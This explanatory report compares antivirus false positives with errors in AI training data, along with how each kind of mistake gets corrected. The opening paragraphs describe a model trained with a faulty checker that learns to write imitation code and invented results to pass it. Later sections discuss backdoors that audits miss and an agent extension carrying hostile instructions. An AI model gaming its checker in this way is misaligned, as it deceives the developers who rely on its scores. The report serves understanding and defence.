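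Models can also learn to exploit a checker's mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Random mistakes mostly slowed the learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", a model learned to write imitation computer code followed by an invented result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", a word that doesn't interfere with the arithmetic, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent.

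A checker's average error rate is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the model soon produced more of the wrong answers that the checker accepted.

### Records, base models and audits

A developer can limit the damage from missed errors by recording where each training example came from. A useful record would include the model that wrote the answer, its version, the full prompt and any check the answer passed. If one version of a teacher turns out to be faulty, the developer can find and remove only its answers. The records would also help the developer see whether a supposedly independent checker had learned from the same teacher.

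Such records are easy to keep when a developer generates the data, but much harder to reconstruct for text from the web. A company that secretly distils a rival's model also has a reason not to keep them. An answer with a complete record can still be false, so developers need to check answers as well as keep records.

Choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's protects against hidden traits in lists of numbers, but much less in open-ended text, and the developer may have to start from a worse base model. If a developer wants a small version of its own large model, the difference in size may already give some protection, judging by the Pythia experiments.

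Auditing the finished student can catch problems that earlier checks missed. The most informative comparison is with a second student that started from the same base model but learned from another source. The developer should test both with the system prompt used in training, since a trait may hardly show under a different one. Comparing the student's parameters with the base model's, as Amjith and colleagues did, may also reveal a preference that nobody thought to ask about. But an audit is unlikely to find a backdoor unless the auditor can guess something close to its trigger.

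### Withdrawing a signature and correcting a model

An antivirus vendor can delete a bad signature and send its customers an update within hours, as Microsoft did after the printer attack. Correcting the copies in other vendors' products is harder. VirusTotal says it is not responsible for false positives and refers complaints to the company that made the detection. If 25 engines flag a program, its developer may have to contact more than a dozen companies. Vendors could make corrections much easier by recording when they relied on another vendor's verdict and rechecking the file if that verdict changed. Zhu and colleagues found that engines tend to drop a detection soon after another engine drops it, so some vendors may be doing something similar.

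Training a student model on the false claim that VirusTotal opened in 2006 slightly changes a great many parameters, which also affect its other answers. The model therefore has no single entry to delete, and removing the false date from the training file afterwards doesn't change the model.

The surest remedy is to retrain the student from its base model without the bad examples. That is affordable after a short fine-tuning run, but if the error entered during pretraining, the developer might have to repeat that stage, which is the most expensive. Training the existing model further on corrected answers is cheaper. However, the model may then answer a direct question correctly but still give the old date in an essay or a table, so the developer has to test many different wordings. This method is even less reliable against a backdoor, because ordinary corrections rarely contain the trigger.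 A filter on the model's output can block a known mistake, but anyone who downloads the model's parameters can run it without the filter.

Correcting one model also doesn't correct the models trained on its outputs. An antivirus vendor can update its own product, but the developer of a freely downloadable model can't update the copies on other people's computers or retrain the models that have learned from them.

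Some antivirus engines are trained models themselves, so they have part of the same problem. A vendor that finds false labels in such an engine's training data may have to retrain it. In the meantime, the vendor can add a wrongly flagged file's hash to a list of exceptions. A similar list wouldn't work for a false date, because a language model can express it in too many ways to list.

### Scanner verdicts inside AI systems

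In October 2025, VirusTotal announced that its scan results would appear beside files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. This is useful because some model files can run harmful code when a program opens them. But the scan doesn't show whether the answers in a dataset are true, or whether a list of numbers will pass on a preference for owls to a model trained on it. Users who treat a scan that finds nothing as approval of the data would be repeating the mistake that VirusTotal has long warned about with its green tick.

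In April 2026 VirusTotal described two experimental add-ons that give its verdicts to AI agents. One scans files that the agent downloads and can quarantine them or stop them from running. The other adds verdicts to the text that the agent's model reads. If a user turns on blocking, the second add-on blocks only files whose exact hashes VirusTotal has already flagged. This is a sensible limit, because a verdict on a doctored file would not also block the original. But the limit wouldn't help the maker of a bookkeeping installer that an engine had flagged by mistake. An agent might refuse to install the program, or tell its user that it was malware, without anyone looking at the report.

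The add-ons also supply assessments from Code Insight, VirusTotal's own AI analysis, which can catch what ordinary engines miss. In February 2026 VirusTotal described an agent extension called "Yahoo Finance" that no antivirus engine had flagged. The extension contained almost no code, but it included instructions for users to download and run a program from an untrusted source, and Code Insight detected the danger. A check that works differently adds more than another ordinary engine would, although Code Insight's mistakes could now reach agents directly.

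Researchers at the security company Check Point found a group of accounts working together on VirusTotal to make malicious files look safe, according to The Hacker News' *Crypto Clipper Campaign Abuses Fake Reviews, AI Narrators, and VirusTotal Comments* (2026).

A false label can also spread from an AI system to an antivirus laboratory. G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (September 2026) describes a case in which someone sent the German antivirus company a file, claiming it was malware that the company's products had missed. The sender included a link to an article that supposedly analysed the file. G DATA's analysts found that the file was clean. The article was several months old and gave no file hash, so they couldn't tell whether it was wrong or described a different file. It identified some browser extensions, but downloading them now would give different files from the ones in the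 analysis.

The main problem with the article was that nobody could verify its findings. Its wording made the analysts suspect that an AI had written it, but they could not prove this and considered it beside the point. G DATA warned that news sites often repeat such reports, which makes the reports seem more credible without adding evidence. A laboratory that treated the article as a second opinion could have added a false detection, and VirusTotal might then have shown it to every other vendor. The analysts avoided this by examining the file themselves. If the article had included the file's hash, they could also have found out whether the article's author had made a mistake.
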